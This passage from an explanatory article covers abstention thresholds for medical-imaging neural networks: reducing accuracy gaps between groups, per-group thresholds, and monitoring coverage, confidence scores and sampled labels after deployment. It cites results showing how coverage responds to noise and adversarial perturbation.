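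Jones and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the difference in accuracy between groups before adding a threshold. They used group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which trains a network to minimise the average loss of whichever group has the highest loss. The groups then had similar accuracies at full coverage, and abstention improved the worst group's accuracy nearly as much as the random standard, though small gaps remained on two datasets. The method needs group labels only during training.

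Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group, if the group is known when the network answers. Separate thresholds do not help in the first case, where every stricter threshold lowers the minority's accuracy. In the second case, the minority reaches 90% accuracy at a threshold of 1.8, but the network then answers only 11% of the minority's inputs. The majority is above 90% with no abstention. Equal accuracy therefore requires very unequal coverage, which may mean longer waits for a doctor. Each group also needs enough labelled data of its own.

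### What to monitor, and when to reset the threshold

After deployment, coverage is the easiest thing to monitor because it requires no labels. In the hospital example, coverage over 1,000 scans should stay within about three percentage points of 88.5%, and a fall to 62.5% would be obvious within the first hundred scans. Monitoring the full distribution of confidence scores can also catch changes that leave coverage the same, such as a shift from very high scores to scores just above the threshold. Rabanser and Papernot also suggest statistical tests that compare the network's internal features on old and new inputs.

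In *Failure Detection in Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging*, Ahmed, Dera and colleagues (2022) used a Bayesian network that propagates variance and abstains when the variance of its prediction is too high. To choose fixed thresholds, they added noise to the test images and observed how the variance and accuracy changed with the signal-to-noise ratio. The strictest threshold was based on the median variance of correct predictions at the lowest noise level, so it withholds many correct predictions even on clean images. The table gives its results, in per cent, for slides of colon tissue and CT images of organs.

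| Noise | Tissue, accuracy on all | Tissue, coverage | Tissue, selective accuracy | Organs, accuracy on all | Organs, coverage | Organs, selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 49.7 | 96.8 | 90.2 | 54.0 | 99.7 |
| Low | 79.8 | 38.0 | 97.5 | 89.1 | 51.1 | 99.6 |
| Medium | 65.4 | 25.8 | 97.4 | 78.1 | 37.3 | 96.6 |
| High | 35.0 | 13.6 | 93.2 | 42.5 | 10.2 | 79.7 |

On the tissue slides, coverage fell by almost half at medium noise while selective accuracy stayed at 97%, so an operator would have had a warning before the answers got worse. At high noise, the threshold no longer kept accuracy high on the organ images, but coverage had dropped from 54% to 10%, which an operator would easily notice.

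Coverage was much less useful for detecting deliberate attacks. Ahmed and colleagues made small changes to 400 tissue images in the direction that most increased the network's loss. At one attack strength, coverage fell only from 50% on clean images to 43%, but selective accuracy was just 31%.

Only new labels can show that. Clinicians label the referred cases anyway, but those labels don't measure accuracy on the cases the network answered, so the hospital also needs to check a random sample of the network's answers. A sample of 200 would contain about three errors on average before the mix of scans changed and about 11 afterwards. An alarm set at eight or more errors would go off less than 2% of the time if nothing had changed, and about 87% of the time after the change. Weekly checks would produce about one false alarm a year. The hospital should sample each important group separately,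 because a small group's errors barely affect the total.

A planned change, such as a new scanner, is a reason to collect labels before relying on the old threshold. Until the hospital has those labels, clinicians can read every case.

If an alarm goes off without a known cause, the right response depends on what has changed. If the mix of familiar cases is different, reweighting the data and setting a new threshold may be enough. If a scanner is faulty, it is better to repair it than to set a threshold for its images. If the new labels show that the network's high-confidence predictions are wrong as often as its low-confidence ones, no threshold will improve accuracy, and the network needs retraining.
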